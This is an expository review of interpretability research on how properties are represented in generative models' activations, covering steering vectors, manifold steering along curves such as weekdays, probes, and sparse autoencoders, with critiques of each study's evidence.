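To compare two codes, Wang and Ponce took the directions from the first and measured how quickly the picture changed along them at the second. They then correlated these rates, on a logarithmic scale, with the rates along the second code's own directions. The average correlation was 0.93 in BigGAN and between 0.92 and 0.99 in GANs with a simpler architecture. In the two versions of StyleGAN, it was 0.64 to 0.73 in Z and 0.87 to 0.89 in W.

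These correlations are high partly because the rates span 5 to 10 orders of magnitude. Two codes can correlate well even if they agree only on which directions matter. The measure also doesn't capture what changes, so a direction that turns the head in one picture and replaces the background in another would score well if both changes happened equally fast.

Even so, the result may help explain why global edits in W work for short steps but fail for longer ones. The synthesis network responds strongly to roughly the same directions everywhere, so a short step along one of them may have a similar effect on many faces. But the codes spread along different directions in different parts of W, so a long step can take a code into a region the synthesis network was not trained on.

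The directions with almost no visible effect also complicate comparisons by cosine. Suppose u is an effective edit, and n₁ and n₂ are two directions that barely change the picture. All three have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The edits u + n₁ and u + n₂ have a cosine of 0.5, yet they produce nearly the same picture. Two editing directions with a low cosine may therefore change the picture in nearly the same way.

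### Diffusion models

A diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes it over many steps. The network that does this is often a U-Net, which compresses the noisy picture into a small bottleneck layer and then expands it again. A researcher can edit either the noisy picture x or the bottleneck activation h.

*Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space* (Kwon, Jeong and Uh, 2022) reports that applying the same shift to the bottleneck activations, h, had much the same effect on different pictures, and that scaling the shift up made the effect stronger. In the terms used for GANs, this would make the shift an approximately global displacement direction, at least for the kinds of picture tested.

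In *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models through the Lens of Riemannian Geometry*, Park and colleagues (2023) edited the noisy picture x instead. Like Local Basis, they computed a Jacobian, here for the map from x to h, and used its singular vectors as editing directions for one picture at one step. The local subspaces of different pictures were most similar at the beginning, when x is almost pure noise, and became less similar as the pictures took shape. A direction taken from one picture should therefore work best on another in the early steps, which determine the coarse layout.

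The two findings are compatible, because a direction can be global in h and local in x. If d is the shared shift in the bottleneck, the matching small change δ to a noisy picture has to satisfy

J(x)·δ = d.

Since the Jacobian J(x) varies from picture to picture, δ generally has to vary too, even though d stays the same.

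## What happens when a model is steered along a straight line or a fixed direction?

Researchers can score an edit more precisely in a language model than in a generated picture, because the model outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A fixed direction can fail in a language model for two reasons. The values of the property may lie on a curve, so that the displacement changes direction from one value to the next. Or the later layers may respond differently to the same displacement in different texts, even if the property moves every activation along the same line.

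### Days, months, letters and ages

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, examined the first case in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. They asked it questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and similar ones about months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages. For each prompt, they recorded the activation at the last token in a late layer and kept its first 64 principal components. They then averaged the activations of all prompts with the same answer, which gives one point per day for the weekday questions, and fitted a cubic spline, a smooth curve that passes through every point.

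The points for the seven days lie in order around a loop, as Engels and colleagues had already found in 2024. The points for the months also form a loop, while those for letters and ages lie along open curves.

The researchers also fitted a curve to the model's outputs. For each day, they averaged the probabilities of the seven possible answers, with an eighth category for all other tokens. They measured the distance between two such lists, p and q, as

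d(p, q) = ‖√p − √q‖ / √2,

which is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with no overlap. The outputs form a loop as well, because the model gives most of the remaining probability to neighbouring days. If the answer is Friday, for instance, Thursday and Saturday are more likely than Monday.

In *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, Goodfire steered a model from one day of the week to another along two paths, a straight line and the spline. They call following the spline manifold steering. For each path, they computed 50 points between the two days' average activations, inserted each point into the model's run on 16 prompts, and averaged the outputs. On the curved path from Monday to Thursday, the probability moved to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. On straight paths, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle the most likely tokens sometimes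 weren't days.

They scored each output p by its distance from the nearest point q on the output curve,

−log(√(p₁q₁) + √(p₂q₂) + …),

and added these distances over the whole path. The result is 0 if the outputs never leave the curve. The table gives this score, along with the correlation between distances in activation space and distances along the output curve.

| Task | Correlation, distance along the activation curve | Correlation, straight distance | Output score, curved path | Output score, straight path |
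|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

By this measure, the curved paths gave outputs about 2.8 times as natural as the straight ones, averaged over the four tasks.

The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. If each step from one age to the next has about the same length, the distance along the curve from 20 to 60 is about 40 steps, whether the curve is nearly straight or tightly coiled. Distances along two open curves with evenly spaced ages therefore have a correlation near 1, whatever the curves' shapes. Straight distances between outputs would also stop growing once the probabilities no longer overlap, so 20 would be as far from 40 as from 80. Comparing straight distances in one space with distances along a curve in the other puts the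 straight line at a disadvantage.

The steering comparison is also uneven. The spline from Tuesday to Friday passes through the average activations for Wednesday and Thursday, so we would expect the model to output "Wednesday" and "Thursday" on the way. The straight path uses only the Tuesday and Friday averages. The output curve also passes through the average outputs for the same days. A harder test would be to fit the activation curve without Wednesday and check whether steering still produces "Wednesday" at the right point on the path.

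Another difference is that manifold steering changes only the 64 components and keeps the rest of each prompt's activation, while the straight path overwrites all of it. Some of the odd outputs could come from this loss of information about the prompt. Running a straight path within the same 64 components would show how much of the difference in outputs is due to the curve.

### From outputs back to activations

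In a reverse test, Wurgaft and colleagues chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it. The search began with a straight line in activation space and adjusted ten control points of a smooth path until the outputs matched. The resulting path bent towards the activation curve. On a scale where 1 means exactly on that curve, it scored 0.77 for weekdays, 0.75 for months, 0.78 for letters and 0.47 for ages. The straight lines scored between 0.23 and 0.42.

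This is better evidence than the first test, because the search targeted only the outputs. Many different activations could produce the same output, so the search might have found a path far from the natural activations. But the score is lenient. It counts only the dimensions in which the curved path extends, so the new path could deviate in other dimensions without affecting the score. For months, letters and ages, the search also included a small penalty on activations whose length differed from that of the end points. That penalty alone favours curved paths, because the middle of a straight line between two points on a sphere is closer to the centre than its ends. The weekday search had no penalty and scored about as well, so the penalty probably doesn't explain the result.

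Another experiment used a property with two coordinates. The researchers assigned ordinary nouns to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model 2,048 words from a random walk over it. From this text alone, the model learned which words were neighbours, and its activations formed a domed sheet. Moving along one coordinate of the sheet changed the predicted row while the column stayed the same, and moving along the other did the reverse. If the row is the property and the column is the content, this is the kind of edit one would want for dogs and cars, made on a curved surface. But the researchers fitted the sheet using each word's true position on the grid, and nobody has such a map for most properties of natural text.

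Each point on the weekday curve is also an average over many prompts, which can hide differences between them. In the larger Llama 3.1 70B, the researchers grouped the questions by the number of days to add, from 1–5 up to 16–20. Each group formed its own circle, and the circles stacked into a curved, cylinder-like shape. The model's answers were less certain when there were more days to add. Steering around any of the first three circles still produced the days in order, so the loop also held for harder questions.

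### A car that blurs and jumps

Wurgaft and colleagues repeated the comparison with a small world model, a network that predicts what will happen next in an environment. It receives a picture of a car in a valley and an action (push left, push right or do nothing), and predicts the next picture. Its encoder compresses each picture to 64 numbers. They divided the car's possible positions into 100 bins, averaged the encoder's activations in each bin, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages.

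They then moved the activation from one representing the car near the bottom of the valley to one representing it near the goal, high on the right-hand slope, and used the network's decoder to produce an image at 20 points along the way. On the curved path, the car moved smoothly up the hill. On the straight path, the car blurred or its position became ambiguous, and then it jumped to the end.

The activation curve bends back on itself, so the activation for a car at the far left wall is close to the activation for a car near the goal on the right. Straight-line distances were therefore almost uncorrelated with distances along the output curve (0.06, compared with 0.99 for distances along the activation curve). However, the "output" here is a set of probabilities for the car's position, not the predicted picture. The researchers computed these probabilities from the activation's distances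 to points on the fitted activation curve, so the agreement between the two curves is partly built in. The same problem affects the reverse test, where the average distance from the activation curve was 0.29 for the path found by the search and 2.22 for the straight line. The decoded pictures don't have this problem, because the decoder is part of the network and doesn't use the fitted curve.

A linear probe nevertheless predicted the car's position from these activations with an R² of about 0.95. As with latitude on the globe, the position can be read quite accurately along one direction even though steering along a straight line does not move the car properly. The wall and the goal are close together in activation space, but a probe can tell them apart by a small, consistent difference.

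### What the next number will be

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied a continuous property in another language model, Llama 3.2 1B. They gave it long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution, such as one with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution. The researchers treat these probabilities as the model's belief about the distribution's mean and standard deviation.

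As the mean varied from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation fixed at 100, the activations formed a curve. They formed a second curve as the standard deviation varied from 20 to 200 with the mean fixed at 500. Similar shapes appeared in several models from three families.

They then took activations for a mean of 300 and added half the difference between the average activations for 700 and 300. The model's predictions moved to a mean of 500, but their standard deviation was far above 100. Moving the activations along a spline through the averages instead kept the standard deviation much closer to 100.

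A straight path didn't have to fail in this way. The researchers made these edits in the last layer, after which only a normalisation and a linear map remain before the model turns its scores into probabilities. Without the normalisation, the halfway point would have the average of the two sets of log-probabilities, apart from a constant. For exact normal distributions, that average is

½·[−(x − 300)² / (2·100²) − (x − 700)² / (2·100²)] = −(x − 500)² / (2·100²) + constant,

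which is a normal distribution with mean 500 and standard deviation 100, exactly as intended. The extra spread must come from the normalisation or from the ways in which the model's probabilities differ from an exact normal distribution, for example in numbers far from the mean. A property can therefore be continuous without forcing its activations onto a curve.

It's also unclear how unnatural the wide predictions are. In another experiment, the list switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700 after 1,000 numbers. The mean of the model's predictions adapted quickly, but their spread widened and took about 300 tokens to return to its old value. So even without steering, the model's activations left the curve fitted for a standard deviation of 100 on the way from 300 to 700. Steered activations may not pass through the same region, but being off the fitted curve doesn't by itself make an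 activation unnatural.

The result most relevant to the question of dogs and cars comes from changing the mean and the standard deviation together. Sarfati and colleagues measured how the activation moves as the mean changes with the standard deviation fixed at 100, and as the standard deviation changes with the mean fixed at 500. They added the two displacements to predict the activations for other combinations, but the predictions did not match the actual averages. The displacement for a change in the mean therefore depends on the standard deviation, just as the displacement for a change in size might differ between dogs and cars.

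### A family of probes

In 2025, Yocum and colleagues proposed linear field probes, which read such a property with many directions instead of one. Each value μ has its own probe Ψ(μ), which varies smoothly with μ, and the predicted value is the one whose probe has the highest dot product with the activation. Sarfati and colleagues trained nine such probes, for means from 300 to 700 in steps of 50. The probes identified the correct mean 87% of the time in the first layer and 99% in the last, compared with 11% for guessing. Probes for neighbouring means pointed in similar directions, and the researchers could approximate the probe for 350 from its neighbours without training it.

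The researchers trained a probe to distinguish means of 300 and 350 in the first layer, then applied it to 350 and 400, to 400 and 450, and so on. It transferred only to nearby values, and its accuracy fell with distance. They interpret this as a sign of curvature, but it can also happen on a straight line. A threshold halfway between 300 and 350 puts both 400 and 450 on the same side, so the probe would get half of them wrong even if its direction were perfect. The transfer test is evidence of curvature only if the threshold is reset for each new pair.

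The differences between the nine probe directions are more informative, since a single direction would be enough on a straight line. But probes are filters, and their direction can change even if the direction of the displacement doesn't. Sarfati and colleagues also emphasise that the geometry of the probes differs from that of the activations. And the success of nine probes doesn't rule out that a single regression could predict the mean fairly well, as one did for the car's position.

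Steering by adding the difference between the probes for 700 and 300 again spread out the predictions. Steering along a path that used the whole family of probes kept the standard deviation steady, but only for means from 300 to about 500.

### One concept in many texts

A concept such as trust or refusal has no obvious series of values to arrange on a curve. Researchers usually steer it by adding the same vector in every text. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) asked how much the effect of such a vector depends on the text. They tested 50 concepts in four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each concept, they measured q, the total probability of the tokens that express it. For refusal, these would include "cannot" and "won't".

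Let r be a list with a 1 for each of these tokens and a 0 for every other token. Let J be the Jacobian from the activation to the model's output scores, so that Jv is the change in the scores when one adds a small vector v. The change in q is then approximately

Δq ≈ σ(Jv) · σ(r) · corr(r, Jv),

where the standard deviations σ and the correlation give each token a weight equal to its current probability.

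The first factor, which they call capacity, is large if v changes the output at all. The second, responsiveness, depends only on the text and the concept. Since r contains only zeros and ones, responsiveness equals √(q(1 − q)), which is 0.5 when q is 50%, about 0.1 when q is 1%, and 0.01 when q is 0.01%. So the same vector has a much smaller effect in a text where the concept's words are very unlikely. The third factor, alignment, is positive if v raises the scores of the right tokens relative to the others, and negative if it lowers them.

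In one example, a prompt states that box A is blue and box B is green, then asks for the colour of box A. At the final position, the output was over three times as sensitive to the vector for "green" as at earlier positions, but the alignment was only 0.14. At the earlier word "green", the alignment was 0.88, and adding the same vector had 3.2 times the effect it had at the final position.

Shafran and Geva then compared steering effects across 16,000 texts from the web. The effect was 84% smaller in the quarter of cases with the lowest capacity than in the quarter with the highest. For responsiveness, the same comparison showed a 95% reduction. In the quarter with the lowest alignment, the vector could suppress the concept.

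One study tested whether the best direction changes between texts. It used eight neutral texts per concept and calculated, at each activation, the direction that would promote the concept most. In early layers, the directions for the same concept were nearly at right angles to each other. They became more similar in later layers, but in most of the models their cosine similarity stayed below 0.2.

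Two directions with a low cosine might differ only in components that hardly affect the output, as with the two GAN edits that had a cosine of 0.5 but produced nearly the same picture. To check this, the researchers took the best direction from one text and measured its alignment in another. It had less than 10% of the alignment of the second text's own best direction in early layers and at most 40% in later ones, so the differences do affect the output.

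These results concern how the later layers respond, though, rather than how the data manifold bends. Suppose a concept shifts activations by (1, 0) in every text. For an activation (x, y), the later layers give the concept a score of x + 3y in one text and x − 3y in another. The directions that raise these scores fastest are (1, 3) and (1, −3), which have a cosine of −0.8. Steering either text along the other's best direction would lower its score, although the shift (1, 0) raises both scores by 1.

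A fixed direction can also be useful even if it isn't the best anywhere. Suppose the best directions for many different texts each have length 1 and have pairwise cosines of 0.2. Their average has a cosine of about √0.2, or 0.45, with each of them, so it is a better guess for a new text than the best direction from any other single text.

Shafran and Geva's own steering experiment supports this. For each concept, they found the 128 directions to which the output was most sensitive on average across texts, and trained a linear probe that could use only these. These "causal probes" are fixed vectors, yet steering with them scored 17% to 118% higher than steering with ordinary probes, depending on the model, on a combined measure of concept expression and fluency. They were only slightly less accurate at detecting the concept (90.4%, compared with 93.8% for ordinary probes). They often steered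 about as well as a difference-of-means vector, which is also fixed and much simpler to compute.

### The case for directions that don't depend on context

In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue that the design of language models forces some directions to be the same in every text. The final layer computes each token's score as a weighted sum of the activation's entries, using the same weights for every text. Part of each attention step is also a fixed linear map. If a list of weights w gives the correct value of a feature in every text, then two activations with the same value can differ only at right angles to w. This readout therefore depends only on the activation's position along one fixed direction.

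The argument is sound, but it assumes that a single readout w works for every text, and whether such a readout exists is most of what we would want to know about a global direction. The argument doesn't show that a given feature has one, since a model can also use a feature through its nonlinear layers. The theorem also covers only readouts, so it allows cases like the earlier example with K classes, where one readout worked for every class although the displacements were at right angles to each other.

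An experiment with a small transformer supports the link between linear outputs and linear readouts. Saurez and colleagues trained it to do division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around as on a clock face, and replaced the usual linear output layer with a nonlinear one. The model answered about 95% of new problems correctly, but a linear probe on the same activations was correct only about 20% of the time. In some runs the numbers formed circles anyway, and in those runs the probe succeeded. The numbers were thus linearly readable because they lay on a circle, where the direction from one number to the next keeps changing.

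They also tested whether a word gives the direction for its meaning. If so, the activation for "France" should resemble the activation for "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In each attention head of LLaMA3-8B, they compared the activation for each class word with the average activation for indirect descriptions. The word was more similar to descriptions of its own class than to those of other classes in 91.5% of heads for countries, 97.6% for animals, 86.0% for cartoon characters and 89.6% for emotions. If the words and descriptions were unrelated, this would be expected in about half of the heads.

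Some of the direction for "France" therefore carries over from the word to its descriptions. But the comparison averages over many descriptions, which removes the differences among them, and a head counts as a success even if the advantage is tiny. The result is compatible with Shafran and Geva's, because there can be a shared component even when the later layers respond very differently.

Practical evidence also supports fixed directions. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, cites work that found directions for truthfulness, refusal and sentiment, and notes that steering vectors have the intended effect on average for many behaviours. Goodfire accepts that straight steering works when a concept lies on a straight line. However, Tan and colleagues reported in 2024 that a vector that works on average can still do nothing or have the opposite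 effect on many texts.

### Why are steering vectors unreliable?

Braun looked for features of the training examples that predict whether a steering vector will work. He used Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 sets of two-answer questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Each steering vector was the difference between the mean activations for the two answers. Steering was more reliable for behaviours where the differences for individual questions pointed in similar directions, and where the activations for the two answers were well separated along the vector.

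Braun concludes that steering fails when a single direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents the behaviour. But examples can agree poorly even without a curve. Suppose every difference is the same displacement s plus independent noise three times as long. Each difference would then have a cosine of about 0.32 with s, but averaging a few hundred examples would still recover s well. The averaged vector should therefore steer reliably despite the low agreement, which isn't what Braun found. Either the examples have no common displacement, or it is so short that adding it has little effect compared with the other variation between texts.

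Braun also trained vectors on seven types of prompt. For a given behaviour, the vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. Behaviours that were hard to steer with one type of vector also tended to be hard to steer with the others, so a poor choice of training prompts is less likely to be the main problem.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, offer an explanation that doesn't require curvature. They assume that every concept has one fixed direction. But a model has to represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so these directions can't all be at right angles to each other, and moving the activations along one also moves them along others.

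For any given text, an ideal step leads from its current activation to one that expresses the new concept fluently. A steering vector averaged over many texts will miss this step by some angle. Two vectors that miss it by 30° on opposite sides have the same cosine with it, 0.87, but one may lean towards the target concept and the other towards a competing one. If the ideal step is the axis of a cylinder, the direction in which a vector leans away from that axis determines whether it helps or hinders. Gao and colleagues prove that the ideal step alone isn't enough to determine which side is better, because that depends on the mixture of concepts in the text.

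Tests of the hypothesis covered 100 concepts, mainly in two language models. One test split each steering vector into a part along a text's ideal step and a part at right angles to it, then shrank the second part. Stronger steering was then needed both to make the concept appear and to make the output incoherent. The hypothesis predicts both effects, but so does the simpler explanation that shrinking one part shortens the whole vector, which then changes the output less.

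Gao and colleagues also tested whether texts with similar ideal steps needed similar steering strengths, and found almost no correlation (−0.034). This fits the hypothesis and suggests one can't predict how a text will respond from directions alone. It would also fit the idea that texts differ in responsiveness, since the probability of a concept's words can vary widely between texts whose ideal steps are nearly parallel.

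The explanations don't exclude each other, and more than one may apply to the same vector. They do make different predictions:

| Possible cause | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| The property's values lie on a curve | Short steps work and long ones fail, but a curved path succeeds, even at values left out when fitting it |
| Later layers respond differently in different texts | The displacement is the same in all texts after correcting for noise, but its effect varies with capacity, responsiveness or alignment |
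| Directions for different concepts overlap | Vectors of equal length and at equal angles to a text's ideal step have different effects, even for short steps |
| The examples have no common displacement | Displacements from different groups of texts disagree even after correcting for noise |

Wurgaft and colleagues have good evidence for the first cause in weekdays, months and the moving car, where they knew the order of the values in advance. They list refusal, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and persuasion as concepts that still need testing. Many of the vectors that people find unreliable are for behaviours like these, and it isn't known whether a model represents such behaviours along a curve.

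## Can many local directions together describe the whole manifold?

Researchers could steer along the weekday curve because they knew the order of the days and could use it to fit the curve. Nobody has such an order for refusal or persuasion. A sparse autoencoder finds directions without labels, so a group of those directions might reveal a curve nobody knew to look for.

### A circle made of straight lines

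A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation x as

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_c·d_c,

where b is a fixed offset, the directions d have length 1, and the coefficients z are non-negative and mostly zero. Training makes the approximation accurate while limiting how many directions are active at once. Researchers call a direction together with its coefficient a feature.

Suppose the activations lie on the circle (cos θ, sin θ). Two perpendicular directions can describe all of it. With an offset b = (−1, −1), their coefficients are 1 + cos θ and 1 + sin θ, which are never negative, and both directions are active almost everywhere. A dictionary could instead contain twelve directions spaced 30° apart. Every point is then within 15° of one of them, and using the nearest direction alone leaves an average of 2.3% of the squared length unexplained. The twelve directions take up more of the dictionary,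 but only one has to be active at a time. Training an autoencoder with a large dictionary and a tight limit on active directions therefore favors splitting the circle into pieces.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish three cases. They assume that each activation is a sum of points from a few manifolds, one for each concept present.

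- **Capture.** A small, fixed group of directions reconstructs every point on the manifold. The group has no more directions than the smallest flat space around the manifold has dimensions, which is two for a circle and three for a helix.
- **Shattering.** Each direction is active on its own stretch of the manifold, and the stretches hardly overlap.
- **Dilution.** Several directions are active at each point and their stretches overlap, so the manifold uses many more directions than it needs.

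A dictionary of directions provably captures a manifold under three conditions. The dictionary must contain k directions that span the k-dimensional flat space containing the manifold, the cosine between any two of its directions must be less than 1/(2k − 1), and the reconstruction must be accurate. The limit on the cosine is 1/3 for a circle and 1/11 for a curve that needs six dimensions. The proof assumes an ideal procedure for choosing the active directions, whereas a real autoencoder chooses them with one quick calculation. It also assumes that the dictionary contains the right k directions, which training doesn't guarantee.

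### Dilution in a language model

Bhalla and colleagues first trained autoencoders on artificial activations of 128 numbers. Each activation was the sum of points from four manifolds, drawn from a collection of 48 that included circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. The dictionary had 512 directions, and the researchers varied the number of active directions from 3 to 25. The autoencoders captured the manifolds best with about four active directions. Because a sphere alone needs three, even the best autoencoder could only partly capture the four manifolds in an activation. When more directions were active at each point, many of them were redundant.

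They then trained five types of autoencoder on activations from Llama 3.1 8B and analysed those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For concepts such as temperature, age and weekday, the variance explained kept rising as they added directions, well past the number of dimensions each manifold needs, so the autoencoders had diluted the manifolds. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* gives the example of temperature, where a feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" is active at one end of the manifold and a feature for extreme heat is active at the other.

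A feature can be local in one coordinate of the manifold and recur along another, so the piece it covers needn't be a single stretch. Calendar years, for example, lie along a helix. Some features were active once every ten years and seemed to encode the last digit, while others encoded the decade.

Different autoencoders also divide the same manifold differently. When Bhalla and colleagues compared dictionaries, the individual directions matched poorly, but the features' coordinates for points on a given manifold were highly consistent. So two autoencoders that find different "hot weather" directions may still describe the same temperature curve.

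### Putting a rhyme back together

One example of fragmentation, from Goodfire, is a manifold in a language model that arranges words by how well they rhyme with "-ore". Perfect rhymes such as "door" are at one end, "car" is farther along, and "wire" is at the other end. Goodfire lists 23 autoencoder features that reconstruct the manifold. Their automatically generated labels include words beginning with "Hor", the token "Horde" in gaming, human evolutionary history, party names in legal opinions, and boundaries between XML tags.

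None of the labels mentions rhyme, but 17 of the 23 describe words or fragments that contain the letters "or". Someone who read the whole list might guess that it had something to do with the sound "or", but one label alone would probably suggest a feature about spelling or gaming. The labels may also be wrong, because another model wrote them from examples.

To recover such a manifold, one has to know which features belong together. Similar directions are a poor guide, because the two directions that capture a circle are perpendicular, and two that cover distant stretches may be too. Bhalla and colleagues use the features' activity instead. Let s_i be 1 if feature i is active and −1 if it isn't. They fit the Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets:

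p(s) ∝ exp(Σ J_ij·s_i·s_j + Σ h_i·s_i).

The number h_i accounts for how often feature i is active overall. The coupling J_ij measures how strongly features i and j depend on each other after the model accounts for all the other features. It is positive if they tend to be active together, as under capture, and negative if they exclude each other, as under shattering. Dilution produces a mixture of positive and negative couplings. An algorithm then groups features that have strong couplings of either sign, and PCA shows the shape of the space that each group spans.

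On colours, weekdays and temperature, the couplings separated the features of different manifolds more clearly than cosines did. A simpler measure, the probability that one feature is active given that another is, worked about as well. The test was small, with only three features per manifold, which the researchers had chosen using labels. Without labels, the method recovered manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for the degree of measurement error in scientific text. The researchers still call such grouping a workaround, because diluted features give conflicting evidence about which ones belong together.

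### A curve that counts characters

Grouping features helps more if the model itself uses the resulting curve. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) show that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses such a curve to predict line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to work out how many characters the current line contains and whether the next word will fit.

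The researchers identified ten features, from a dictionary of ten million, that track the character count. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters, for example, and another between about 45 and 65. Features for higher counts cover wider ranges. The researchers also averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. These averages form a twisting curve, and six principal components explain 95% of their variance. For most counts, two features are active, and their relative strengths give an approximate position on the curve. A reconstruction from all ten features follows the curve closely, with slight kinks near the feature directions.

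Here the features act as local coordinates, each covering part of the manifold and overlapping with its neighbors. Yet a single linear probe also predicts the count, with an R² of 0.985. If the counts were evenly spread, that would mean a typical error of about five characters, similar to the error the researchers report for a set of 150 probes, one per count. One readout works well even though the displacement keeps changing along the manifold, as with latitude on the globe.

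The curve matters for what the model does next. Some attention heads compare the character count c with the line width w by rotating one curve relative to the other. In a simplified version, both lie on a circle at 2° per character, and the head rotates the count by 10°. The dot product of the two is then

cos(2°·(w − c) − 10°),

which is largest when five characters remain, for any line width. If the model had only one number for each quantity, it could scale and shift them before multiplying, but the product would have no peak at a fixed difference. The peak in this simple version is broad, since the value is still 0.87 when 20 characters remain. The real curve's extra dimensions can make it sharper, and the model combines several heads with different offsets.

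Gurnee and colleagues also changed the count directly in the model's activations. In a prompt with 42 characters on the line, they subtracted the average activation for that count and added the average for another, only within the six dimensions. This changed whether the model predicted a line break. The result is good evidence that the model uses the curve, though one prompt can't show that the same displacement works in every text. Some features also split further by line width, so the curve depends somewhat on context.

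They call the many separate features a "complexity tax" on the explanation, since one rotation of a curve becomes a long list of interactions between pairs of features. But they could draw the curve only because they knew which quantity to measure. They warn that this approach takes much of a researcher's time and may not work for concepts that are harder to put in order.

### Regions with their own directions

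Another approach is to build the local structure into the method. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide activation space into regions and give each one its own small set of directions. They use a statistical model from 1996 called a mixture of factor analysers, and fit it as follows:

1. Group a sample of four million activations into K clusters, and use the cluster averages as starting points for the region centres μ₁, …, μ_K.
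2. Give each region k a matrix W_k with ten directions, so that activations there have the form x = μ_k + W_k·z + noise, where z contains ten coordinates.
3. Adjust the centres, directions, noise and region sizes together until 100 million activations become as probable as possible under the model.
4. For a new activation, compute the probability that it belongs to each region and its ten coordinates there.

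They fitted models with about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions to Llama 3.1 8B and the smaller Gemma 2 2B. Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National", and others covered a broad theme such as film genres. Larger concepts spanned several regions. When a language model judged the themes of 670 regions, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, but only 20% shared it with all three.

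The main test was whether researchers could find and change the part of an activation that carries a particular fact, such as a city's continent. In a fourth task, the target was the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The DAS method learns the relevant subspace from labelled examples.

| Model and task | PCA | Sparse autoencoder | Regions | DAS |
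|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| Llama, answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

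Regions outperformed the autoencoder on every task and PCA on all but one. On Gemma, using only the regions' centres hardly changed the results for the three facts about places, but accuracy on answer position fell from 80% to 39%. A property can therefore correspond mainly to the region an activation lies in, or to its position within that region.

Shafran and colleagues also steered the models by moving activations towards a region's centre. The median score for expressing the concept and writing fluently was about twice that of autoencoder features on Gemma and about a third higher on Llama, except at one Llama layer, where the results were worse. Using more regions brought no consistent improvement, and a written instruction to discuss the concept worked better than either method. This test used only the centres, so it doesn't show whether the local directions are good for editing. Moving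 towards a centre also replaces part of the original activation, which would be a problem for someone who wants to enlarge a car without changing anything else about it.

A model made of many local regions can need far more parameters than an autoencoder. With 4,096 numbers per activation, 32,000 regions need about 1.4 billion parameters for their centres and directions, while an autoencoder with 32,768 directions needs about 270 million for its encoder and decoder together. When Bhalla and colleagues trained a region model on Llama for comparison, it explained only about 55% of the variance, though other training settings might have done better.

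Region models have a more basic difficulty when several concepts are present at once. Suppose size has ten distinguishable stretches and pose has twelve. A dictionary can represent every combination with 22 local directions by adding one for size to one for pose, whereas a region model may need 120 regions, one for each combination. It needs fewer if the directions within a region cover one of the two properties, but the number can still grow quickly with more curved properties.

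### Blocks instead of single directions

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, keep the sum and change its parts. Their block-sparse featurizers replace each single direction with a block of b directions, which together span a small flat space. A basic version processes an activation in four steps:

1. A linear map computes b coordinates for every block, and these can be positive or negative.
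2. The method computes the length of each block's list of coordinates, which measures how strongly the block's concept is present.
3. It keeps the k blocks with the greatest lengths and sets all the others to zero.
4. It multiplies the remaining coordinates by their directions and adds up the results to reconstruct the activation.

Training minimises the reconstruction error. Since the choice of blocks depends only on length, there is no penalty for using all of a block's directions, and so no incentive to cut a circle into pieces. The coordinates must be able to take either sign, because two perpendicular directions with non-negative coordinates and no offset would reach only a quarter of the circle.

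Fel and colleagues tested the idea on artificial sums of known manifolds and measured how much of each manifold's variance a method recovered. Three versions of the block method recovered 93 to 97%, an ordinary sparse autoencoder 53%, and the region model 38%. The region model does badly because its weights are probabilities that add up to one, so it averages the candidate regions, whereas the data contain their sum. Adding the contributions of its subspaces instead raised its score to 88%, so the subspaces were mostly right. However, the artificial data had exactly the structure that the block method assumes, which real activations may lack.

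The true manifolds in DINOv3 are unknown, so the methods were compared by how many bits each needs to describe an activation to a given accuracy. Blocks save bits because one label identifies several directions. Choosing 8 of 10,000 three-direction blocks takes about 91 bits, whereas choosing 24 of 30,000 separate directions takes about 278. Both require the same number of coordinates, so the saving comes from the labels. Blocks of two to four directions gave shorter descriptions than single directions or larger blocks. Description length is a fairer measure than reconstruction error alone, which always falls as blocks get larger.

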